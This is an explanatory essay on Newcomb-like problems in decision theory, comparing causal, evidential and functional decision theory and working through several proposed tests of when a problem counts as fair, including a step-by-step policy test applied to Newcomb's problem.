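# Fair and unfair Newcomb-like problems: in which standard cases do payoffs depend only on the agent's policy?

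## Newcomb's problem and the complaint that it is unfair

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on more than her choice alone. Its main rival theories agree about most everyday decisions but disagree about Newcomb-like problems, thought experiments in which some fact about the world tends to match the agent's choice although the choice did not cause it. In the standard cases, the match arises because a predictor works out beforehand what the agent will do and sets her payoff accordingly. Philosophers have used these problems to test the theories by comparing the payoffs of agents who follow each one. People whose theory does badly often reply that the problem is unfair. Assessing that reply requires a standard of fairness. One proposal is that a problem is fair when the payoff depends on what the agent would do, and not on how she decides to do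 it.

### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a version with exact numbers. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor forecast her choice earlier and put the million in box B if and only if he expected her to one-box. He got 99% of his past forecasts of this kind right. He has now left, and nothing the agent does can change what is in box B.

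| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars stand for whatever the agent cares about, so that twice the money is twice as good. The whole dispute comes from two ways of reading the table. Within either column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more. But the predictor is rarely wrong, so nearly everyone ends up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and the top left is far better.

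### What the three theories recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act by what it causes. Her choice cannot change what is in box B, so she holds its contents fixed while she compares her options. Let p be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends it. The predictor can follow this argument too, so an agent who acts on it will usually find box B empty.

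Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the agent is not already certain what she will do. If she learned that she had one-boxed, she should be 99% confident that the box was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had two-boxed, she should be only 1% confident that it was full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

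In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If we imagine the sum coming out differently, we imagine it doing so on both calculators. In the same way, when an FDT agent imagines her decision function returning "two-box", she imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. She therefore expects $990,000 on average from one-boxing and $11,000 from two-boxing, so she takes one box.

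EDT and FDT therefore assign the same dollar values to the options in this problem. They differ over which correlations matter. EDT considers anything the act is evidence for, while FDT considers only what depends on the output of the decision function, so they diverge when the correlation comes from something like a medical condition that nobody used to forecast the choice. FDT also has a problem that the older theories do not. It requires supposing that a function returns something other than what it does return, which is a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to reason from one. Wolfgang Schwarz strongly criticizes FDT on this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published version of his referee's report on their paper. The gap matters little for Newcomb's problem itself, since everyone can see what FDT's defenders want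 it to recommend.

### The complaint

One-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers about this by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Gibbard and Harper, who developed an early form of CDT, gave the classic answer in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In a passage that David Lewis quoted three years later in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, they observe that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the one-boxer's million doesn't show that she reasoned well, because the predictor chose to reward people who were disposed to make a mistake.

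Lewis, himself a two-boxer, adds that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time a typical two-boxer chooses, box B is empty, and the most she can get is $1,000. A typical one-boxer is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Their winnings differ because different sums were available to them, and whatever was in box B, each would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. As Lewis puts it, "The riches were reserved for the irrational". Schwarz makes a similar point with air travel. People who fly first class tend to be richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket in order to become rich.

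Causal decision theorists need not find this strange. Schwarz describes it as standard lore in decision theory that an agent can sometimes be better off irrational, and one of his examples involves no predictor. Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free while the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so two rational clones would each serve five years, while two irrational ones would each serve one. Causal decision theorists can also accept that it pays to be a one-boxer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor made his forecast, because the commitment would then help to cause the million to be there. She denies only that this is a reason to leave $1,000 behind once the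 forecast has been made.

One-boxers have an answer to the remark about different sums on the table. In the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica says that two people face the same choice when they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Neither she nor her opponent Chloe could see into the opaque box, so by this standard they faced the same choice, and Erica concludes that her being richer does show that Chloe is irrational. Chloe replies that she was unlucky and might have gone home with $1,001,000. Erica answers that winnings on a single occasion are the wrong thing to look at. They still disagree about whether the unseen contents of the box are part of the agent's situation, and comparing their winnings cannot settle that.

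### Why the complaint does not settle the matter

Gibbard and Harper assume in their remark that one-boxing is irrational. Lewis saw this and asked whether everyone should still agree that a good enough predictor can arrange for rational people to end up poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers need not agree.

Lewis imagines that the predictor instead leaves a million exactly when he expects the agent to make the choice that EDT condemns, and that the agent knows this. If EDT condemns either choice, that choice is a nearly certain sign of a million, so EDT also recommends it, which is a contradiction. If EDT ranks the options equally, it condemns neither, so the predictor leaves nothing and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, which contradicts the equal ranking. By the evidential standard, then, no predictor can openly reward the irrational choice,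 because announcing the reward makes the choice rational. (The argument doesn't cover a predictor who pays people for which theory they follow rather than for what they choose.) Someone who holds that standard can therefore consistently reject the moral that Gibbard and Harper draw, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the complaint in a different way. They agree that one can always build a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. The rule is bad in general, but it does well if a reliable predictor rewards agents who follow it and punishes everyone else. That success wouldn't make it a good theory, and a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in the same way.

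The reply, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards any agent he predicts will one-box, whatever her reason. An agent can expect $990,000 whether she one-boxes because she follows EDT, because she follows FDT, or because she thinks transparent boxes are unlucky, provided the predictor reads all three equally well. A two-boxer can expect $11,000 whether she reasons from causal decision theory or simply takes everything she can. The alphabet predictor, by contrast, refuses to reward agents who choose the same option for a different reason.

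The reply shows only that the predictor pays for the choice he foresees, not for the reasoning behind it. It does not show that one-boxing is rational, because he would pay for one-boxing even if it were a mistake.

### Actions, policies and algorithms

To say exactly what a predictor pays for, we need to distinguish the agent's action, policy and algorithm, which ordinary talk of "what the agent chooses" conflates. An action is what the agent does in the situation that arises. A policy maps every observation the problem could present to the action she would take on seeing it, or to the probabilities with which she would take each action. An algorithm is the procedure that produces her policy.

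Suppose three commuters can each take the train or the bus, and the station board shows either "on time" or "delayed". Ann estimates both arrival times every morning and picks the earlier, and her estimates always favour the train when it is on time and the bus when it is delayed. Bo makes no estimates and follows his father's rule, which is to take the train when the board shows "on time" and the bus when it shows "delayed". Ann and Bo run different algorithms but have the same policy, because they would make the same choice whatever the board showed. Cy always takes the train. When the board shows "on time", all three take the same action, but Cy's policy is different because he would still take the train if the board showed "delayed".

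Payoffs can depend on a person's action, policy or algorithm. The railway charges everyone who boards, so the fare depends on the action. An employer who hires only people who would switch to the bus in a delay is selecting on policy. If he is a good judge of character, he can turn Cy down for how Cy would act in a delay, even if the train is running on time and Cy may never face one. An employer who gives Ann a bonus for her arithmetic and gives Bo nothing is rewarding the algorithm, since the two would act alike on any morning.

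Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, gives an example of the last sort that is close to the alphabet predictor. An agent who picks X over Y is paid $10 if she picks it because X comes first in the alphabet, and $0 if she picks it because she wants the money. Yudkowsky calls this problem unfair and contrasts it with a plain offer of $10 for X and nothing for Y.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and a closed lid on the other, whatever the predictor has done. Her policy therefore specifies only one response, which is to one-box, to two-box, or to do each with some probability, and calling that policy her choice causes little confusion. In other problems, such as the version where box B is also transparent, what she sees before choosing could have been different. Her policy then includes what she would have done if she had seen something else, and a predictor can pay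 her based on that.

### Why sort problems this way

For any decision theory, someone can describe a problem in which its followers lose, so if every loss counted against a theory, every theory would be refuted. For example, CDT and FDT agents both lose if a mind reader gives a million dollars only to those who follow EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and conclude that no theory can beat all its rivals in every problem. Schwarz, who rejects FDT, makes the same observation against them, noting that an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent where somebody is set on punishing such agents.

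So a loss should count against a theory only if the problem did not single that theory out. If an agent loses because of what she would do, her theory is at least implicated, since its purpose is to guide what she does. But if she loses because of the theory's name, and would have lost whatever it advised, the loss is no evidence about whether the advice was good. Sorting problems into fair and unfair is an attempt to exclude the second kind of loss before comparing theories by their winnings.

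Whether a problem counts as fair matters a good deal, at least for FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they add that nobody has yet made the notion of fairness precise. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that EDT's followers tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems but denies that this vindicates EDT, because the success does not generalise to other problems.

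Schwarz objects to the definition of fairness. He says a causal decision theorist can agree that the outcome of a fair problem should depend only on the agent's behaviour, but still insist that Newcomb's problem fails this requirement, because what she gets also depends on what is in the opaque box, which is entirely outside her control. Yudkowsky and Soares count the problem as fair because the predictor filled the box according to what he expected her to do.

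## Choosing a test: what payoffs may depend on

Whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends on whether money placed in a box beforehand, based on a prediction of the agent's choice, counts as a reward for the agent's behaviour. Decision theorists have proposed several tests to settle such questions, each specifying what a payoff may depend on. The five below run roughly from strictest to loosest.

### Equal options

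On the strictest test, a problem is fair only if every agent has the same options, with the same payoffs, when she acts. In a Newcomb-like problem, this means the boxes must hold the same contents for everyone. The idea comes from the causal decision theorist's reply that one-boxers got rich because larger sums were available to them. James Joyce, in a 1999 book on CDT, gives that reply to a character called Rachel, who took the $1,000 and missed the million. Irene, who refused the $1,000 and got rich, asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the refusing type, and Rachel admits that she does. But according to Joyce, Rachel is wishing for Irene's options, and she can still think that Irene chose badly.

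Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, turns this answer into a condition on comparing people's winnings. He argues that such a comparison shows who chose rationally only if the agents had an equal opportunity to succeed. An agent's opportunity is her circumstances, meaning how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now. The condition fails in his example Bluecomb, where an observer puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and everyone else takes both, the one-boxers get rich even though each leaves $1,000 behind and gains nothing by it. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem has the same flaw. If the predictor works from a brain scan, only people with the right neural property get a chance at the million.

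Wells also describes a case that passes the test. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so the people who take the box for free end up richer because they chose better.

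He then adds a predictor to separate EDT from CDT. After the coin has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it, and sets a light. The predictor turns the light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to buy. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

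Suppose the predictor never errs. An EDT agent who sees that the light is on reasons that if she buys, he must have foreseen it, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. She is therefore certain to gain $3,000 if she buys. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only two-thirds likely and the box is worth about $2,667, so she buys. With the light off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000, so she also buys. She knows in advance that she would buy either way if she looked, and that this would lose her $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the fee to avoid looking and takes the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin toss determined the contents of the box for both agents, so Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer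 because of her choices.

In *Equal opportunities in newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed defends EDT against this argument and denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which the claim is true. He argues that Wells's example could describe four different problems. In each, EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though EDT's followers typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which both groups have the same opportunities and CDT's followers do worse. So even comparing agents with equal opportunities has not settled which theory does better.

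It is also unclear what counts as an opportunity. In a separate paper, Ahmed considers Frankfurt cases, thought experiments about free will in which a person acts on her own, but a bystander who can foresee her choices would have stepped in had she been about to do something else. Ahmed reads these as Newcomb problems and argues that anyone who excuses two-boxers for lack of opportunity must say that certain opportunities are available in Frankfurt cases too. *Newcomb University* mentions a definition of Ahmed's that opponents of CDT could use to block the claim that an agent's bad outcomes were the only ones available to her.

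The equal-options test is attractive because it removes luck from the comparison. But it treats the contents of the opaque box as luck, which one-boxers don't accept. An agent disposed to one-box would have found something different in the box, and the test doesn't account for that connection.

### Actions already taken

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) uses "mechanism" to mean the complete method by which a problem computes its payoffs. A mechanism may include coin tosses, stored values and any facts about the outside world. A problem is action-determined if no step of its mechanism depends on anything about the agent except actions she has already taken. Ordinary bets and purchases qualify, as do sequences of choices in which an agent's earlier actions change her later options. Two people can therefore fairly face different options if their own earlier actions caused the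 difference.

Yudkowsky defines the test by the mechanism because a record of past payoffs can mislead. He imagines two vaccines. Everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken B was ill for a month, so the payoff seems to depend only on the choice. But B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day, and by coincidence nobody with the second genotype has ever taken it. The mechanism depends on genotype, so the problem fails the test despite the record. A problem can also pass when the recorded payoffs vary, since a coin toss in the mechanism can give different payoffs to people who are alike in every relevant way.

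CDT does best on action-determined problems because everything in them that depends on the agent's choice is a later effect of that choice, and a CDT agent considers exactly those effects. Yudkowsky says that no other agent or algorithm can outperform a CDT agent on these problems, and that she would never pay to bind herself in advance. He also sees some justice in holding people accountable only for what they have done, not for what somebody else thinks they will do. The definition of an action-determined problem also avoids favouring CDT by name.

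Newcomb's problem fails this test because the predictor uses a choice the agent has not yet made. Wells's problem with the light fails for the same reason, though he designed it to give everyone an equal opportunity. The tests are therefore not perfectly nested.

A commenter on the essay *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* reaches the same verdict on Newcomb's problem using a different definition. The commenter says the predictor is unfair because he punishes people who pick the most useful option, and usefulness is a causal notion. But the predictor never checks which option is more useful.

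### Decisions the agent is certain to face

Yudkowsky's preferred test relaxes the rule about timing. A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism uses no facts about the agent except what she chooses in decisions she definitely faces, sooner or later. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor predicts everyone equally accurately. Its mechanism uses a single choice twice, once to determine whether the box is filled and once to determine which boxes the agent takes.

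Any action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since "the action she took" can always be rewritten as "what she chooses in that decision". Yudkowsky stresses that the looser test doesn't allow payoffs to depend on any further information about the agent. The agent makes the same number of choices under either test, and those choices, together with any coin tosses, determine what she gets. The only difference is that a choice may now have effects before she makes it, through somebody who foresees it.

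Yudkowsky argues for this test with an imaginary agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem, a single table gives the odds of each payoff for each possible choice, and the table is the same for every agent. Gloria knows the table and makes the choice with the highest expected payoff, so no agent can systematically do better than she does on these problems. For example, when Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so Gloria takes one box.

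A CDT agent who hears about a particular problem early enough can tie with Gloria by binding herself in advance. Gloria does better when the CDT agent learns of the problem only after the predictor has moved. Yudkowsky imagines a CDT agent, Reena, who can make binding resolutions but doesn't know which problem is coming. Her best resolution is to do whatever Gloria would do in all future problems of this kind, and once she makes it, she behaves exactly like Gloria.

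Gloria's record shows that everyone in a decision-determined problem chooses from the same table, so a loser can't complain that the winner's row would have paid her less than it paid the winner. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this record makes Gloria rational, and the record alone couldn't show it, because he defined her as the agent who picks the best row.

Yudkowsky also raises the obvious objection that the purpose of deciding is to bring about good effects through action. On this objection, a predictor who responds to the decision in some other way is no better than one who pays people for believing that the sky is green. He answers with a story from Derek Parfit. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises a passing driver a reward once they reach his home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for him, so the driver sees that he would not pay and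 leaves him there. The driver is trying to predict what the man will do, as employers and lenders do with applicants every day, and nobody in the story has any interest in decision theory.

But the story also shows how narrow the test is. The driver forecasts whether a man will pay once he gets home, and a man left in the desert never faces that decision. Read literally, the definition allows only decisions that the agent definitely faces, so it excludes Parfit's case and every other problem in which the forecast determines whether the decision arises.

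### Behaviour in the dilemma at hand

Yudkowsky and Soares drop that restriction. Under their informal standard, a problem is fair as long as the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand".

They apply FDT to a case that the stricter test excludes. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer starts the program, which also sends the agent a letter, if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving it. EDT and CDT agents would pay, so they get the letter. An FDT agent would refuse, so a perfect predictor never sends her one. The FDT agent does better because of how she would respond to a letter that she never receives.

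The words "at hand" exclude payoffs that depend on how the agent behaves in other problems. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, even though the agent is not facing that problem.

The requirement of accurate beliefs has a different effect, which *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* illustrates with two problems. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a trickster pays $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He finds out by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If the simulation believes him, an FDT agent ends up with $1,000 and a CDT agent with $1,001,000. In "Newcomb's Apology", the trickster pays those who would take one box, and the two sums are swapped. If agents know the whole arrangement, including that they may be in the simulation,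 an FDT agent in Newcomb's Revenge takes the extra $1,000 both in the simulation and in reality, and also ends up with $1,001,000.

The essay concludes that deceptive problems cancel out in pairs, so only honest ones help us choose between theories. They cancel if both problems in a pair deserve equal weight. Someone who expects to meet more tricksters of one kind than the other has no reason to weight them equally, so the deceptive problems still matter for that person. The argument gives a better reason to set deception aside when judging a theory's advice than when predicting how well its followers will do.

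### The policy test

"Behaviour" could still mean only what the agent actually does, or it could include what she would have done had she seen something else. The blackmail case requires the second reading, which the policy test makes explicit. In his later account of fair problem classes, Yudkowsky allows payoffs to depend on agents' choices and policies but not directly on their algorithms.

Formally, write π(A) for the policy of agent A. A problem passes the policy test if any two agents with the same policy have the same distribution of payoffs. It follows that there is a function V, the same for everybody, such that

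expected payoff of A = V(π(A)) for every agent A.

Requiring only that V exist is slightly weaker than the test. If one agent received $500 and another with the same policy received $1,000 or nothing on a fair coin toss, V would exist but the payoff distributions would differ. The distinction rarely matters for ranking theories, because the dollars stand for value and only averages count.

In the blackmail case, suppose the blackmailer wrongly sends the letter to a fraction ε of the agents who would refuse. There are two policies to compare (leaving random choices aside):

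- V(pay on receiving the letter) = −$1,000
- V(refuse on receiving the letter) = −ε × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy whenever ε is below 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.0009, at which refusers lose $900 on average. Neither formula has a term for the agent's reasons, so someone who refuses on principle does as well as someone who refuses because she never opens her post, provided the blackmailer misjudges both equally often.

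A recent mathematical definition of a "Newcombian problem" builds this condition in. The problem is a function that takes the agent's policy and the observations so far, and returns the probabilities of the next observation:

ν : policies × past observations → distributions over the next observation

A second function scores the finished sequence of actions and observations, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected score. In the blackmail case, the letter is certain to arrive if the agent's policy is to pay, and arrives with probability ε if the policy is to refuse. Since ν has no input for the agent's algorithm, every problem of this form passes the policy test. The bonus for choosing alphabetically doesn't fit this form, because two agents with identical policies would need different payoffs. The definition covers only policies that assign a single action to each series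 of observations, so a problem in which agents toss coins needs a slight extension.

The policy test and Yudkowsky's test also differ on coin tosses. In Nozick's original paper, the predictor leaves the box empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky points out that the original problem is therefore not decision-determined, since someone who takes one box after a coin toss does worse than someone who takes it after reflection. Under the policy test, these two people have different policies, because the first takes one box half the time and the second always does. The predictor may therefore treat them differently, as long as he treats everyone with the same probabilities alike.

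The case for the policy test is that it extends Gloria's advantage to problems such as transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor acts on what the agent would do after an observation she may never make. An agent who knows V can pick the policy with the highest value, and no agent can do better. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a formulation of FDT that chooses a policy in this way.

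Because the policy test has no requirement about beliefs, it admits some odd problems. Suppose everyone hears that option X pays $10 and option Y pays nothing, when the payoffs are actually reversed. The payoff depends only on the policy, so the problem passes, but the winners are people who pick what looks worse. The test ensures that agents with the same policy are treated the same, but not that sensible agents win.

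Whether a problem passes the test also depends on which observations it can present, so anyone applying the test has to list them first. In Newcomb's Revenge, the trickster shows his simulation a message that the real agent never sees. If that message is on the list, the agent's response to it is part of her policy, and the problem passes. If the message belongs to some other problem, two agents with the same policy for this problem could receive different sums, and it fails.

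The five tests give different results in a few cases. The table's entries for Newcomb's problem and the blackmail case are based on the assumption that the predictor predicts all agents with the same policy equally well.

| Case | Equal options | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Accurate beliefs, behaviour at hand | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for a cheque or an invoice | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
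| Newcomb's problem | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blackmail letter | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Offer with the payoffs secretly swapped | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Million for blue eyes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Formal classes of fair problems

Some researchers have tried to define fair problems by restricting the language used to describe them so that it cannot express unfair ones. Vladimir Slepnev has proposed three classes of problems defined this way, all concerning updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything.

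*Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses a standard object from game theory, a tree of moves for one player and chance. Where the player can't tell two points in the tree apart, she must choose the same way at both. This makes a predictor easy to include, because its simulation of the player can be an earlier point in the tree that she can't distinguish from the real decision. Her policy fixes what she does at every point, and therefore the probability of every payoff.

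In Slepnev's second class, the world is a computer program that can run the agent's program and use the result. The agent has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program would ever stop. The third class replaces the programs with formulas of provability logic, which describes what a formal system can prove, including about itself. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate between the two, beginning with a world that returns 10 if the agent takes one action and 5 if she takes the other.

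Slepnev considers the three classes basically equivalent, but he has not been able to define such a class for ordinary programs without oracles. Ordinary programs take time to run, and an agent's running time is a fact about her algorithm. In the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, for example, the predictor can foresee the choices only of agents who do not think for too long.

In provability logic, the requirement that payoffs depend only on what agents do is called extensionality. If two agents take the same action, they must get the same outcome, and the logic must be able to prove this. These problems present no observations, so an agent's policy is just her action. For every problem that meets the condition, a version of UDT with the right extra axioms, all of them true, gets the best outcome available. With these axioms, the agent knows which action leads to which outcome, much as Gloria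 knows her table.

Without that help, the agent can still lose. For any decision theory in this framework, one can build an "evil" problem that gives the second-best outcome to everyone who chooses what the theory would choose and the best outcome to everyone else. The problem is extensional because all agents who take the same action are treated alike. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. They find it intuitively unfair, although its payoffs depend only on actions, and they do not know of a principled way to correct for it. Decision theorists have not agreed on a formal criterion that excludes such games but keeps Newcomb's problem.

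## Running the test step by step on Newcomb's problem

Even without a formal definition of fairness, anyone who knows a problem's full mechanism can apply the policy test to it by hand. The steps are as follows:

1. List everything the agent could observe before she chooses, and then list her possible policies.
2. Write out the mechanism, from the first event to the payoff.
3. Mark every place where the mechanism refers to the agent.
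4. Compute V, the expected payoff, for each policy, as things stand before she observes anything.
5. Run the swap check. Keep the policy fixed, change the agent's algorithm and then her background traits, and see whether the distribution of payoffs changes.
6. Check that each policy leads to exactly one distribution of payoffs.
7. Look for references to what the agent does in other problems.

If the list of observations omits something the agent could see, her response to it will look like a quirk of her algorithm, and a problem that should pass the test may seem to fail it.

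### The opaque-box version

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, box B is closed, so the agent could observe only one thing. If we leave coin tosses aside for now, she has two policies, to one-box or to two-box.

The agent's policy is what she ends up doing, not what she intends along the way. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rabbi he once knew, who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this was acceptable as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Similarly, an agent who sincerely resolves to one-box but then takes both boxes is a two-boxer, and Yudkowsky assumes that her resolution doesn't fool the predictor.

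With the clock times that Yudkowsky uses, the mechanism is short:

- At 7 a.m. the predictor forecasts the agent's choice. Whatever her policy, his forecast matches it with probability 0.99.
- He puts $1,000,000 in box B if he has forecast one-boxing, and otherwise leaves it empty.
- At 8 a.m. the agent takes box B or both boxes, and keeps what she finds.

The first line contains more than the usual statement of the problem, which gives only the predictor's past success rate. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) discusses Isaac Levi's 1975 objection that a predictor can be right about nearly everyone without being right about nearly every one-boxer. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing every time. He is right 99% of the time, but box B is always empty, so one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000. Levi thought that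 the usual statement therefore left the solution open. Neal responds by requiring that the predictor be right with the same probability, R, about one-boxers and two-boxers.

The policy test also assumes that R is the same for all agents who share a policy. Yudkowsky makes this assumption explicit when he supposes that the predictor is equally reliable whatever algorithm the agent uses. He also remarks that nearly all the problems in the literature treat algorithms alike, because a payoff table has a row for each decision and not for each algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, though, the table's columns are the predictor's forecasts, so we also need to know how those depend on the agent.

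The mechanism refers to the agent twice, at 7 a.m. and at 8 a.m. Both references are to the same fact, whether she takes one box or two. Her name, age, sex, genotype and algorithm don't appear. The two policies are worth the same amounts that EDT assigns to the two acts:

- V(one-box) = $990,000
- V(two-box) = $11,000

If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxers receive R × $1,000,000 on average and two-boxers receive $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist can accept both figures, because V is only the average payoff of agents with a given policy.

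In the swap check, we replace an agent who one-boxes because she follows EDT with one who picks "one-box" because it comes before "two-box" in the alphabet. The new agent also gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. Swapping one two-boxer's algorithm for another's also leaves the payoffs and their probabilities unchanged.

Background traits make no difference. Neal imposes a similar condition from the agent's point of view. Given her choice, nothing else she knows about herself should alter her confidence that the forecast was right. His examples of such facts include living in Paris, having a headache and having hated a decision theory course. If the predictor worked from a trait such as nationality, this part of the check could give a different result.

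Each policy also leads to exactly one distribution, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the predictor errs, and the mechanism gives the probability of that. This check matters more when the agent can see into box B. As Neal notes, someone who would take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full would make any prediction wrong.

The last step is to check whether the payoffs depend on the agent's choices in other problems. In the mechanism above they don't, because the predictor forecasts the choice the agent now faces. But suppose the predictor instead looked up how she had chosen in earlier rounds of the same game. Two agents who would both one-box today could then find different sums in box B because of what they did last week, so today's round would fail the policy test. If we instead treated the whole series of rounds as one problem, the payoffs would depend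 on actions already taken. A CDT agent would then have an ordinary causal reason to one-box in the early rounds, since giving up $1,000 now would make $1 million more likely next time.

Yudkowsky describes results that would rule out the explanation that the predictor relies on the agent's reputation. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, regardless of what the agent did before. If the agent one-boxes five times and then takes both boxes on the sixth, box B is still 90% likely to be empty that time. A predictor who relied on reputation would have filled it. Neal avoids this complication by allowing each person to play only once.

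Opaque Newcomb therefore passes the policy test. It is also decision-determined, but not action-determined, because at 7 a.m. the mechanism uses a choice the agent makes at 8 a.m. It fails the equal-options test, since about 99 in 100 one-boxers find box B full and only about one in 100 two-boxers do. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal options can accept every step of the calculation and still call the problem unfair.

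### Nozick's coin clause

The rule about coin tosses in Nozick's 1969 version comes from a footnote. The predictor leaves box B empty if he expects the agent to randomise her choice consciously, for example by tossing a coin or by deciding to take one box if the next thing she sees is blue.

The rule adds another reference to the agent, this time to her method of choosing, which is why Yudkowsky says Nozick's version is not decision-determined. Neal considers the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms, which everyone would find odd.

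A rule against using logarithms clearly fails the swap check, because two people can both be certain to one-box even though only one of them uses logarithms. A rule against tossing coins is a less clear case. If policies can include probabilities, tossing a coin can change the agent's policy by changing how often she one-boxes.

Admitting probabilities makes the list of policies much longer. There is now one for every probability p of one-boxing, from 0 to 1, and the mechanism must specify what the predictor does about each. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a "dependence function" for this purpose. It takes the agent's probabilities as input and returns the probabilities for whatever depends on her. In Newcomb's problem, we can write F(p) for the chance that box B is full. The agent takes box B in any case, and gets another $1,000 whenever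 she takes both boxes, so

V(p) = F(p) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses one such function in an experiment with a learning program. The predictor has accuracy α and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). The experiment's prizes are $1 and $10, but the function works equally well with the usual sums. At 99% accuracy, F(p) is 0.98p + 0.01 and V(p) is $11,000 + $979,000 × p, which gives the familiar $11,000 at p = 0 and $990,000 at p = 1. Choosing by a fair coin flip is worth $500,500, and one-boxing for certain is the best policy.

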